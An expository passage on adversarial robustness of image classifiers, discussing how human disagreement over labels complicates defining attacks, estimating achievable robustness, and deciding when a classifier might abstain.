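If f* gives probabilities, it is hard to decide when an attack has left it unchanged. Almost any visible edit will change a few people's minds, so requiring exactly the same probabilities would rule out nearly every attack. Researchers would have to choose a tolerance. Suppose that from x to x', the share of people who say "cat" falls by 15 percentage points and the classifier switches from "cat" to "dog". The switch is a sensitivity-based example if the tolerance is 20 points, but not if it is 10, because the attacker has then changed the reference too.

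Disagreement between labellers also affects estimates of how robust any classifier could be. One way to estimate this is to calculate how much a small set of errors grows when an attacker can move inputs towards it, as in Diochnos and colleagues' result for random bits. The standard calculation ignores the labels, so it lets the errors lie anywhere. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) finds that the errors of state-of-the-art classifiers tend to fall on inputs whose labels are uncertain. Restricting the errors in the calculation to such inputs gave more accurate estimates of the achievable robustness.

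The paper also suggests that a classifier could abstain when the label is uncertain. On the picture that divides people 60 to 40, abstaining avoids a contested answer but gives up one that most people would accept. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the classifier is used. Photo-sorting software can leave the picture unsorted, but a car approaching a sign that people read in two ways still has to brake or drive on.
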